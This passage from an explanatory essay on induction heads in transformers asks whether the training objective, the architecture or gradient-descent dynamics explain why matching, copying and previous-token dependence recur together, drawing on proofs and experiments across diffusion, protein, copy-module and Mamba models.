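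It is therefore more useful to distinguish the input, which predictions count toward the loss, and how the loss scores them. HAPAX changes only which predictions count. It shows that repetition in the input is not enough to produce the usual induction heads if predicting that repetition doesn't lower the loss. "The data" and "the objective" are both reasonable names for what changed, and as with weight decay, the choice of name doesn't affect what happens in the network.

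### Other objectives

Another way to vary the objective is to change the prediction task. Masked-token models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Masked diffusion models learn to do this with varying amounts of text hidden, and generate text by filling in blanks over several steps. If next-token prediction were essential to the cluster, induction heads should not appear in these models.

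Induction also appears in diffusion models, in a modified form. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small next-token and diffusion models with the same data and nearly the same design, using three seeds for each model type and depth. Under both objectives, induction emerged abruptly in models with two or three layers but did not develop in one-layer models.

The diffusion circuit can fill the gap in "X _ Y" when "X A Y" appears elsewhere.

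1. A previous-token head records X both at the gap and at A's position.
2. A next-token head records Y at the same two positions.
3. Induction heads in the next layer match these records, attend from the gap to A, and raise the probability of A.

In the standard circuit, the query comes directly from the current token. The gap holds only a mask marker, which is the same for every hidden token, so earlier heads have to supply the query as well as the key. The circuit that fills the gap works whether "X A Y" comes before or after it. In the two-layer models, repetition multiplied the probability of the correct token by a geometric mean of about 60 in both directions.

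Catruna and Radoi found this organisation in all six diffusion models they analysed. Each had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head, and four or five induction heads. Matching, copying and dependence on an earlier layer therefore recur together in models that weren't trained on next-token prediction. But the diffusion models can also attend to later tokens, unlike the next-token models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The models were also small and had no MLP layers.

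*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, larger masked-token models that learn to fill in hidden amino acids in proteins. Both models were at least 99% accurate when the hidden amino acid belonged to a segment with an exact copy elsewhere in the protein. Of the 149 heads that consistently mattered for inexact repeats in ESM-3, 99 mostly attended at fixed distances and 43 favoured particular amino acids. The remaining seven were induction heads, which attended to the matching position in the other copy and promoted the amino acid there. This result shows that induction heads can form without next-token prediction, but not how much the objective matters, because there was no next-token model of the same proteins for comparison.

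Changing the objective can also affect how easily induction develops. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports that predicting the next two tokens instead of one greatly improved induction in models with up to 30 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters and above. There is still no good evidence on large masked-token models of ordinary language, particularly from matched comparisons that measure matching and copying separately.

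### Is the objective a homeostatic mechanism?

The case for **specificity** depends on describing the objective narrowly. Next-token prediction drives almost everything an ordinary language model learns, so by itself it can't explain why these particular properties occur together. Credit for predicting repeated pairs is a better candidate because it explains why matching is useful alongside copying, and why a network might use matching for suppression once that credit disappears.

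Even this narrower cause doesn't determine which circuit forms. Under Şahin and colleagues' attention penalty, training still rewarded copying, and the network copied by attending to a different position. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer induction heads when a separate copying module is available, although the prediction target is unchanged. The objective rewards predicting the repeated token correctly, but whether the usual attention pattern forms depends on what else the network can use to predict it.

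**Stability** looks good, though only over a limited range. Removing credit for repeated pairs sharply reduced induction heads in models with 3 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and across the few seeds tested. All these models were trained on text from the Pile, so we don't know whether the effect is as strong with other data. The results from diffusion and protein models suggest that the relevant cause includes any task, not just next-token prediction, in which an earlier or later copy helps identify a missing token.

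The objective does worse on **independence**, because reweighting predictions also changes the effective data, and masked prediction usually comes with a different attention design.

These experiments complete only half of the **removal** test. They show that removing the credit from the start largely prevents the cluster from forming, but not what happens if researchers remove it after induction heads have formed. The closest evidence comes from *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026), which compares two next-token models with diffusion models that other researchers made from them by further training. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, the 1,000 most important connections before and after the change overlapped by only 0.19 in one pair and 0.09 in the other, where 1 would mean identical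 sets.

Kong and colleagues did not track induction heads, and they warn that the objective, the data and the course of training all changed together. A cleaner test would train an ordinary model until its induction heads were strong, then switch to HAPAX on the same text. If matching survived but copying turned into suppression, the credit for predicting repeated pairs would be sustaining the link between matching and copying. If both survived, the objective would look more like a cause that starts the circuit than one that maintains it.

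## Does the architecture hold the cluster together?

The data and the loss determine how much a network gains by copying, but which of its parts can do the copying depends on the architecture. In the 2022 survey, the one-layer transformers were trained with the same objective as the deeper models and on equally repetitive text, yet they never developed induction heads.

### Enabling a circuit and favouring it

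An architecture enables a circuit if some setting of the network's weights would implement it. It favours the circuit, compared with another architecture, if training is more likely to arrive at such a setting:

P(circuit | architecture 1) > P(circuit | architecture 2)

Comparing two architectures requires the same data, objective and training procedure for both. Suppose induction heads then form in 95 of 100 runs with one architecture and in 20 of 100 with the other. Both architectures enable induction heads, but the first favours them.

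A homeostatic mechanism has to explain why the properties actually occur together, so it isn't enough to prove that suitable weights exist. For example, the HAPAX models had the same architecture as the ordinary models but developed very few strong induction heads.

### Why one layer is not enough

A single head in the first layer can't produce the induction pattern, because it has no record of which token came before B. But many heads in one layer might get the same answer another way.

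Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that they can't unless the layer is very large. Let h be the number of heads, m the number of entries in each vector, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the input. A one-layer transformer that always retrieves the token after the most recent earlier occurrence must satisfy

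h × m × p ≥ c × n

for some constant c. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed, and p needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. If the input doubles in length, the minimum size of the one-layer network doubles too, whereas the two-layer network needs only a fixed number of extra bits.

The proof turns the task into a problem about sending messages.

1. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which, and only she can send a message. She must send at least k bits, because with a shorter message two different strings would look the same to Bob.
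2. They build a sequence of k pairs. Alice's bits are the second members of the pairs. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, then adds a final "?". If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?.
3. At the final "?", the induction task is to retrieve whatever followed the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit.
4. In a one-layer transformer, each token contributes its own term to a head's weighted average, whatever its neighbours are. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her tokens and send Bob the totals, which takes roughly h × m × p bits. Bob adds his own terms and reads off the answer.
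5. Since Alice must send at least k bits, h × m × p has to grow in proportion to k.

Step 4 fails with a second layer, because the vector at one of Alice's tokens may already contain information about the token before it, which belongs to Bob. Adding an MLP layer after the heads doesn't affect the proof, which allows any computation on their output.

The bound is weak for networks of practical size. The one-layer models in the 2022 survey had 12 heads and vectors with 768 entries, so with 16-bit numbers h × m × p is about 147,000, far more than their input length of 8,192 tokens. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for these models, although such a solution couldn't use the usual attention pattern. Training may not produce one. Sanford and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trouble training one-layer transformers on an induction task but succeeded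 with two layers.

The limit also extends beyond induction. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that similar arguments show small one-layer transformers can't check whether brackets are correctly nested.

### What two layers make possible

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can match the last k tokens, for any k, whereas basic induction matches only the current one.

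The first head divides its attention among the k preceding tokens, giving each token three times as much attention as the one after it. For k = 2, the text "A B" leaves the record ¾A + ¼B at the next position, while "B A" leaves ¾B + ¼A. An MLP layer then builds the same kind of record for the most recent tokens. The second head compares the two records using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they match. "A B" and "B A" have a similarity of only 0.6, so if the head multiplies its scores by a large enough number, almost all its attention goes to exact matches. Earlier constructions did this with a third layer or with more heads in the first layer.

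This proof is about what the architecture makes possible. The construction needs vectors with 6S + 3 entries, where S is the size of the vocabulary. For the 65,536-token vocabulary in the 2022 survey, that is 393,219 entries, about 500 times as many as the small models had, so those models can't have been using this construction as it stands.

The proof also doesn't show that gradient descent would find these weights. *What One Cannot, Two Can* includes a convergence result only for basic induction in a simplified network. Training that network adjusts how much the first head attends to each distance and, through a single number, how sharply the second head attends. Everything else starts at suitable values.

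Two layers are not enough when the task gets harder. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the network has to work out from each sequence how far back to look for the token that determines the next one. When the distance could be one, two or three tokens, two-layer transformers failed with every combination of heads tried, but three-layer transformers succeeded. The first layer extracted the probabilities of moving from one token to another, the second combined them, and the third selected the right distance.

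### Giving one layer the missing information

If the problem with one layer is that the keys lack information about the preceding token, supplying that information another way should make a second layer unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a design they call smeared keys. They gave each head one extra trainable number, α, which blends the key at each position with the key at the position before:

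new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁, where s = σ(α)

Suppose that in the sequence "C A B D A", the final A's query scores 10 against the ordinary key for A and 0 against any other key. With s = 1, the keys are unchanged and the head attends to the two As. With s = 0.1, the key at B consists mostly of A's key and scores 9, while each A scores 1. Softmax then gives B about 99.9% of the attention. With s = 0.5, B and the two As tie, so the head has to learn a value of s below one half.

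In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, one-layer models with smeared keys went through the abrupt change in which in-context learning normally improves and induction heads form, but the one-layer comparison models did not. Smeared keys also made the change happen earlier in two-layer models.

These results match the two roles of an architecture, which can make a circuit possible or favour it. In one-layer models, smeared keys enable a circuit that was otherwise unavailable. Ordinary two-layer models can already form induction heads, so the earlier phase change suggests that smeared keys also favour them. But Olsson and colleagues present only one-layer and two-layer versions, and smeared keys might make little difference to a large model with many heads to spare.

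Smeared keys also remove one property from the cluster. A head with smeared keys can match prefixes without a previous-token head, so the dependence on one disappears, while abrupt formation and better in-context learning remain. That dependence seems to come from how standard transformers build their keys.

### Giving the network another way to copy

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University left the attention heads unchanged and instead added a small module at the end of the network that can copy by itself.

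The copying module sits next to the final layer, which turns the network's last vector into probabilities for the vocabulary. Like an attention head, the module gives each earlier position a share of its attention. The probability it assigns to a token is the total share of the positions where that token stands. The network then mixes the two distributions:

P(v) = (1 − λ) P_vocab(v) + λ P_copy(v)

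The network sets λ separately at each position, using one learned signal that promotes copying and another that cancels it when nothing in the text fits. The training text and the next-token target stay the same, and copying earns no extra reward. The module adds about 0.5% to the parameter count of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Godey and Artzi tested the trained models on 64 random tokens repeated once (128 in total) and counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3. Ordinary models had 13 to 15, while models with the copying module had 4 and usually concentrated induction in a single strong head.

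Yet the models with fewer induction heads copied better. When at least some of their layers could attend to the whole text, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. The ordinary models got worse as the repetitions moved further apart. With 1,024 random tokens repeated once, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 on the second half, worse than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly across its vocabulary.

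The researchers repeated their runs with other seeds only at 135 million parameters, where they report prediction quality but not the number of induction heads. But the fall from 13 or more heads to 4 is probably too large to be due to the seed alone, since the number varied much less across Şahin and colleagues' ordinary runs.

The module's own contribution is clearest in models whose attention heads can look back only 256 tokens. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in texts of up to 64,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. The model found the number in 14.3% of trials without the module and 99.4% with it.

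### Why are there fewer induction heads?

One explanation is that the copying module leaves little for induction heads to do. The loss falls as P_vocab's logit for the correct token B rises, and the rate is

(1 − λ) × P_vocab(B) × (1 − P_vocab(B)) / P(B)

Suppose P_vocab(B) is 1%. Without the module, λ is 0 and the rate is 0.99. If λ is 0.5 and the module puts all its probability on B, then P(B) is 50.5% and the rate falls to about 0.01. A developing induction head that raises B's logit would then get about a hundredth of the training signal it would get without the module.

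Godey and Artzi emphasise that the copying module also affects how the rest of the network learns. During training, the error at the output has a component for each of roughly 49,000 vocabulary tokens, but in the 135-million-parameter model, passing back through the final layer reduces it to a vector with 576 entries. They calculate that this step removes more than 99% of the gradient's size. The copying module scores positions in the text instead of vocabulary tokens, and it preserves up to 85% of the gradient's size at early positions. On their account, this extra pathway helps the network learn features that make copying easier, so the network needs fewer induction heads.

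The pathway was tested in the smaller model by training the copying module as usual but stopping its gradient from reaching the rest of the network. The module lowered the average loss by 0.031 per token with the gradient intact, but by only 0.008, about a quarter as much, with the gradient blocked.

This result, which comes from a single seed, supports their explanation of why the module improves prediction. But they did not count induction heads in the experiment, so the result doesn't show why their number fell. Even a count might be hard to interpret, because the network with the blocked gradient also used the module much less. If its induction heads returned, the cause could be the blocked gradient or the greater need for other ways to copy.

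In the same study, Godey and Artzi also trained models that read text one byte at a time. Their vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the 576-entry vector, so the final layer no longer compresses the gradient. The module didn't improve these models' predictions, but they used it slightly more than the token-based models did. If the module still reduced the number of induction heads, the bottleneck couldn't be the explanation, and the simpler account, that the module does the induction heads' work, would look much stronger.

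On either explanation, repetitive text and a reward for predicting it produce the usual number of induction heads only when no other component does the copying.

The copying module could arguably count as an induction head, since it attends to an earlier token and makes the network more likely to predict that token. But its copying is built in, because its attention to a token can only make the network more likely to predict that token. An ordinary attention head has separate output-value weights, which can raise or lower the attended token's logit.

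### Networks without attention heads

Recurrent networks are a more radical change of architecture because they carry forward a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps a vector for every earlier position. The older recurrent networks that Chan and colleagues trained failed to learn in context. Newer ones called state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, do better.

*Towards Universality* (2024) finds that Mamba uses a mechanism similar to the one in transformers to complete "A B … A", with slight differences in implementation. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compares several architectures on associative recall, where a network sees pairs of items and has to give the partner of one of them. Transformers and Based succeeded fully, using induction. Mamba and DeltaNet came close, while H3 and Hyena failed.

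Mamba's induction came from its short convolutions, not from the state-space part that carries information forward over long distances. The convolutions mix the vector at each position with the vectors at a few positions just before it.

A simplified recurrent network shows why this mixing is useful. Let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that stand for A, B and C, and let the state be a matrix that starts at zero. On reading "A B C", the network adds baᵀ to the state at B and cbᵀ at C. When A appears again, it multiplies the state by a:

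(baᵀ + cbᵀ)a = b

The result is the vector for B. To add baᵀ at B's position, the network needs both A and B there. A short convolution can supply A, similar to what a previous-token head or a smeared key does.

The fixed state creates a problem that transformers don't have. At most d vectors with d entries can all be perpendicular to each other, so with a large vocabulary some associations overlap and retrieval becomes less accurate. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that both the state and the vectors have to grow with the vocabulary.

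The comparison of architectures also tested Mamba without its short convolutions, on a second, hierarchical retrieval task. Mamba could then learn a form of induction that resembles attention. As with the copying module, which part of the network performs a function depends on what other parts are available.

| Architecture | What links a token to the one before it | What does the copying |
|---|---|---|
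| Standard transformer | usually a previous-token head | induction heads |
| One-layer transformer with smeared keys | blended keys | induction heads |
| Transformer with a copying module | probably still a previous-token head | mainly the module, with a few induction heads |
| Mamba | short convolutions | components other than attention heads |

The function therefore recurs in Mamba, and so does the method in outline, which is to link each token to its predecessor, look up the current token and produce whatever followed it. This is more than a shared ability, because a network could copy in other ways. But the cluster isn't the same, because Mamba has no attention heads. The prefix-matching score doesn't apply to it, and knowing that it can copy gives no reason to expect a previous-token head.

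The abstraction problem arises here too. A broad kind, "induction mechanism", could include mechanisms in both transformers and Mamba, but it would support fewer inferences than "induction head" does within transformers. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem how well interpretability findings transfer beyond transformers.

### Applying the four tests

Changing the architecture affects whether the cluster appears. Induction heads don't form in a standard one-layer transformer, but they do if it is given smeared keys. Adding a copying module makes them rarer. But these changes were all in place from the start of training, so they don't show whether the architecture sustains induction heads that have already formed.

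A researcher could test that by adding a copying module to a trained model and training it further. Godey and Artzi point out that others have already added similar components to models such as GPT-2, so the experiment is feasible. If the induction heads then faded, that would mean they had persisted partly because the model had no other way to copy.

The architecture explains very well why an induction head usually depends on a previous-token head, but it explains much less about why heads that match also copy. In the survey's models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes strongly but lowered the logit of the attended token. The architecture allows both kinds of head, so the heads that copy must be more common largely because training rewards correct predictions.

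The architecture's stability depends on the range of networks considered. In standard transformers with at least two layers, induction requires bringing in information about the preceding token, whatever the seed, language or model size. But researchers regularly change architectures. Convolutions, copying modules and recurrent layers can alter which component does induction, just as architecture can affect which circuit a network learns for modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. A claim about induction heads therefore needs to specify the class of networks it covers.

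Independence is the hardest test to pass. Godey and Artzi kept the text and the target fixed, but their module changed how much an induction head could still reduce the loss and the gradients that reached the rest of the network. How much a head can reduce the loss depends on what the other components already predict. If a copying module is ready before induction heads form, it could leave them less loss to reduce, so the effect of an architecture may depend on which of its parts learn first.

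## Do the dynamics of gradient descent hold the cluster together?

Many different settings of a network's weights can give the same loss. The data, the objective and the architecture determine which settings give a low loss, but gradient descent reaches one of them by small steps from a random start. If the path affects which one it reaches, the dynamics of training might explain why networks keep learning induction heads.

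A network with three weights shows how the route can matter. Suppose its prediction is s + uv, the target is 1, and the loss is ½e², where e = 1 − s − uv is the remaining error. The network can reach zero loss by using s alone, the product uv alone, or a mixture of the two. Gradient descent increases the weights at these rates:

rate for s = e

rate for u = v × e

rate for v = u × e

If s starts at 0 and the other two weights, u and v, start at 0.1, s at first grows ten times as fast as they do. With very small steps, training ends with s at about 0.94 and uv at about 0.06. If u and v start at 0.9 instead, training ends with s at about 0.07 and uv at about 0.93. The loss is zero in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

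Memorising a common phrase is a little like s, because one part of the network can do it alone. An induction head is more like uv, because each part is useful only when the others are in place.

### A model with 19 quantities

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified a two-layer transformer enough to follow its training from start to finish. Each sequence lists N item–label pairs and then repeats one of the items, and the network has to produce that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors that change with every sequence, so memorising them does not help.

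If each vector has D entries, the network has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of D. They assumed that all weights start at zero and that each step uses the average gradient over every possible sequence. They also assumed that rotating or reflecting all the items and labels together, or all the position vectors, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

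The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Let G be the part of the average gradient that controls how strongly a head matches one item with another.

1. Rotating or reflecting every item with a matrix R turns G into RGRᵀ.
2. The distribution of the data is the same as before, so the average gradient must be the same too. Therefore G = RGRᵀ for every such R.
3. If R flips the sign of one entry in each vector, it also flips the sign of the off-diagonal numbers in that entry's row and column of G. They can equal their own negatives only if they are zero.
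4. If R swaps two entries, it swaps two numbers on the diagonal of G. All the diagonal numbers must therefore be equal.

So G is a single number multiplied by the identity matrix. Similar arguments reduce the other parts of the gradient to one or two numbers each, for a total of 19. Weights that start at zero already have this structure, and every update preserves it.

When the researchers trained the network, only three of the 19 quantities grew large:

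- α makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose recorded item matches it.
- γ makes the network output the label that the second head has retrieved.

Three of the 19 quantities together form the induction circuit. When the researchers trained the network again with the other 16 held at zero, these three changed in almost the same way as before, but slightly faster. The circuit can therefore form without the rest of the network, at least in this model.

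### Why copying comes before matching

Under further assumptions, Muşat and colleagues proved that γ always develops first, β second and α last. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so it retrieves an average of everything in the context. That average contains a small amount of the correct label, so copying it lowers the loss. Once the network copies what the second head retrieves, that head can lower the loss further by attending to the right place. It can start to do this because the untrained first layer also records a little of each item at its label's position. Once both the copying and the second head's attention have developed, attending to the previous token in the first layer lowers the loss substantially, and α grows quickly.

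The second head in this model has no output-value weights of its own. It passes on whatever it attends to, and the final layer learns whether to copy it. The model therefore better explains why matching and copying develop in the same circuit than why they develop in the same head.

The time before γ emerges grows in proportion to N, the number of pairs, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². Doubling N makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to form. Longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed in Aoyama and colleagues' language models, but those models learn from a prediction at every position. Here the model learns only from the final prediction, so extra pairs just add distractors.

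### Why the change is abrupt

The same dependence between parts can explain why induction heads form suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues compare the circuit to several quantities that matter only through their product. In the simplest version, three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent increases a at the rate

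bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. When the three numbers learn together, they barely move for a long time and then rise quickly, because each one speeds up the others. When b and c are fixed at 1, a approaches its target without a plateau.

Singh and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call clamping. They hold one computation in its finished state throughout training, so the network has to learn only the rest. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters with randomly assigned labels, and the network had to predict the label of one of them. Without clamping, a two-layer network first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for some time, then rose abruptly to almost 100%.

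The abrupt stage lasted about 200,000 training iterations when the network had only one active second-layer head and had to learn everything. When the researchers supplied a finished previous-token subcircuit, the stage lasted about 75,000 iterations. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They conclude that three subcircuits interact: one records the previous token, one matches and one copies.

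They also found that adding more characters to the data delayed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, whereas adding more labels delayed copying but not matching. Matching and copying therefore have separate learning speeds, yet in ordinary training neither helps much until the other is ready. This dependence accounts for why the circuit forms abruptly and why matching and copying appear at about the same time, so the dynamics do help explain the cluster.

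### Simple solutions can delay induction

Networks often pass through a simpler solution before reaching their final one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a different chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

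Suppose a sequence with two possible tokens begins "A B A B A B A". A network that only counts tokens would favour A, which has appeared four times to B's three. A network that counts pairs would notice that B has followed A all three times. If every set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that B comes next is

(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

To count pairs, the network needs a version of the induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current token.

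Two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains went through three stages. They began by treating all tokens as equally likely, then predicted from single-token counts, and finally switched quickly to pair counts. One-layer transformers never made the final switch. Edelman and colleagues suspected that single-token counting was slowing the networks' learning, so they trained others on chains in which those counts carried no information. These networks learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original chains. Both groups of two-layer networks ended with the same kind of solution, so single-token counting seems to have delayed the induction head without preventing it from forming.

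The researchers analysed a simplified model to see why this happens. At the start of training, the gradient pushes the second layer towards matching, but it mostly pushes the first layer towards attending to the current token, which isn't useful for induction. The gradient pushes the first layer to attend one token back only after the second layer has begun to match. Muşat and colleagues later proved that their own model learns in the same order, with the previous-token head forming last. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this order in full transformers is less clear.

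Their analysis also predicted that, while learning to look one token back, the first layer would develop a preference for looking back three, five and other odd numbers of tokens, although only the previous token is useful. The researchers found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the induction head formed. This is good evidence that the path training takes has effects of its own, since neither the task nor the final solution requires looking three tokens back.

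### A subspace that training does not leave

The 19-quantity result covers one task and one small model design. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a broad class of tasks in which the next token depends on short blocks of tokens scattered through the context. These include ordinary induction, matching several tokens at once, and chains in which one look-up leads to another.

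Their theorem concerns a small subspace of the possible weights, where every direction has a simple meaning. For a head in the first layer there are four directions when the blocks are pairs:

- attend to the same token;
- attend to the token that usually goes with it, as "Obama" goes with "Barack";
- attend to the same position;
- attend to the position just before.

A head in the second layer can do any of these four things, but its query and its key can each use either the original vector or what the first head wrote there. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 directions. The first layer has four and the output layer has eight, so a two-layer network with one head per layer has 28 in total.

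If the weights start inside this subspace, gradient descent keeps them there. The proof relies on two symmetries in the data. Renaming tokens consistently, while keeping the usual pairs together, turns a valid sequence into an equally likely one, and so does changing the distance between blocks. When tokens are renamed, a network inside the subspace renames its answer in the same way, so its attention and loss stay the same. The average gradient therefore doesn't change under either symmetry, and only combinations of the simple directions have this property. Each update adds one of these combinations to weights that already have the same form.

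The theorem depends on six assumptions, which ordinary language models satisfy at best approximately.

| Assumption | How ordinary language models differ |
|---|---|
| Each common token has one usual partner, and all such pairs are interchangeable | Words have many associations of different strengths |
| Blocks appear at random distances from each other | Grammar and layout make some distances more likely |
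| Rare tokens get new vectors in every sequence | A rare word keeps its vector, so a network can memorise it |
| Token and position vectors are fixed and perpendicular | Networks learn the token vectors, which overlap |
| Each head's query and key weights train as one matrix | They train as two separate matrices |
| Output-value weights are fixed and write to separate parts of the vector | They change during training, and heads can write to the same part |

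The last assumption matters most for the cluster, because output-value weights make an ordinary induction head copy instead of suppress. The researchers sketch how the theorem might extend to trainable output-value weights but do not give a complete proof. The theorem also uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, while real training estimates it from one batch at a time.

### Staying in a subspace and being drawn to it

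Real networks start from random weights, which almost certainly lie outside the subspace, and the theorem does not cover where training takes them from there. Musat and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the subspace is invariant but show only by experiment that it attracts training from outside.

A loss with two weights illustrates the difference:

L = (x − 1)² − y² + y⁴

When y is exactly 0, the slope in the y direction is also 0, so gradient descent never changes y and the line y = 0 is invariant. But if y starts at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, y grows by about 20% at each step, and training soon moves far from the line. If the loss has +y² instead of −y², the line is still invariant, but y shrinks by about 20% at each step, so training moves towards the line.

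The experiments suggest attraction. In two-layer networks initialized at random, the weights became more aligned with the subspace during training. The researchers also trained two five-layer networks, each with about 32 million weights, on a task that requires two look-ups in a row. They then removed the part of the trained weights that lay outside a 1,428-dimensional subspace. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 95.3% in one network and stayed at 90.6% in the other.

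Very little of what these networks had learned therefore lay outside the subspace. But these were attention-only networks trained on artificial tasks designed to have the right symmetries. The result doesn't establish that a language model's weights would behave the same way.

### Competition with memorised associations

In the two-layer network, four of the 28 quantities grew appreciably. Three were α, β and γ, which belong to the induction circuit. The fourth, δ, produces in-weights learning, in which the network answers with the current token's usual partner. When Musat and colleagues kept only the first three in the trained network, it correctly answered 75% of the questions that required the context, compared with 77% for the full network. Removing any one of the three reduced this to 5% or less. With δ alone, the network correctly answered 99% of the questions that required a memorised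 pair.

The single quantity δ is easier to learn than the product of three, so it develops first. Once it has, it reduces the gradient that the induction circuit receives. Let f_r be the share of rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and let f_v be the share of common tokens with an unusual continuation. Memorised pairs then give the right answer for a share (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) of the data. The loss there is already close to zero, so it no longer pushes the induction circuit to grow. What remains is the gradient from the rest of the data, and the circuit's total gradient shrinks by the factor

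f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

For example, if 10% of tokens are rare and 20% of common tokens have an unusual continuation, the memorised pairs cover 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the data, and the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. With no rare tokens and no unusual continuations, the factor would be zero and the induction circuit would receive no gradient. A copying module can have the same effect when it predicts repeated tokens before the induction heads do.

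The factor describes the gradient at a given setting of the weights, so it doesn't follow that the head takes 1/0.28, or 3.6, times as long to form. It is exact only when the memorised associations are very strong and the vocabulary is very large. The proof also assumes that a common token's usual partner never turns up elsewhere in the context by chance. Without that assumption there is a further error, which is roughly the number of pairs in the context times the share of common tokens, divided by the number of different common tokens. In a network like theirs, with four pairs and 16 common tokens, the frequencies in this example would give

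4 × 0.9 / 16 ≈ 0.23

That is nearly as large as the factor itself, so the formula is better for explaining why memorising delays induction than for predicting the delay in a small network.

Another theorem in the same work covers burstiness. If the relevant pair appears b times in the context, the induction circuit's gradient is about b times as large as with a single appearance. Each appearance adds the same push towards matching and copying, while the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average. Three appearances would raise the factor of 0.28 to about 0.84, nearly offsetting the effect of memorising.

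The burstiness result holds only when the context contains many more pairs than b. With 100 pairs and three appearances, the error is roughly 3%. In the bursty sequences that Chan and colleagues used, the relevant character made up three of eight pairs, so the theorem would be a rough guide at best. It still offers a possible reason for their finding that burstiness favours in-context learning, since more copies in the context give the circuit a larger gradient.

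### Circuits that appear and fade

Memorising can also overtake in-context learning later in training. Chan and colleagues saw some networks drift this way, and *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) investigates why. "Coopetition" means that two strategies compete but also help each other. In the small transformers the paper studies, in-context learning develops faster, but in the long run training favours context-constrained in-weights learning, which relies partly on associations stored in the weights. The network therefore becomes good at in-context learning and then loses the ability, even though the data, loss, architecture and update rule stay the same.

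The study also found that when the exact example in the question appeared in the context, the long-run preference for the other strategy disappeared and in-context learning persisted.

This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the path of learning matters. Someone who knew only where training was heading would not expect these networks to learn in context. In Waddington's picture, the ball passes through the in-context strategy on its way down the valley, so what a researcher finds depends on when she stops training.

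It is also a problem for anyone who hopes gradient descent keeps the cluster together, because the process would be as unreliable as Slater's thermostat. Language models may be different, since researchers find strong induction heads in fully trained ones. Ordinary text keeps supplying new names and rare phrases that a network can't memorise, which could be enough to preserve the circuit.

### How the starting weights choose among induction circuits

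An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it can form in three ways in a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks from different starting points to see which circuit each would develop. They used only rare tokens, so memorising could not help.

They restricted training to the seven directions that make up the three circuits, and started only two of these above zero: matching in layer 2 that uses layer 1's record of the previous token, and matching in layer 3 that uses layer 2's record. After training, they tested each circuit by itself and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

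| Layers of the winning circuit | Starting weights that favoured it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | strong matching in both layer 2 and layer 3 |
| 1 and 3 | strong matching in layer 2 |
| 2 and 3 | strong matching in layer 3 |

Only the last row is easy to explain, because that circuit uses the matching that started out strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from matching in layer 2 even though it doesn't use that matching. The researchers suggest that this happens because the circuits interact. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 can share a previous-token head in layer 1, so they help each other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs to use the same layers differently, so it competes with both. If the circuit in layers 2 and 3 starts strong enough to hold back the one in layers 1 and 3 but not strong enough to win, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 can take over. The outcomes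 fit this account, since the boundary between competing circuits was sharp and the boundary between the two cooperating circuits was gradual.

The starting weights made less difference to the properties of the winner. All three circuits match, copy and depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Similarly, induction heads recur across seeds in larger models, though their exact location varies. However, restricting training to seven directions left little room for anything other than an induction circuit, so the experiment can't show how often unrestricted training would find one.

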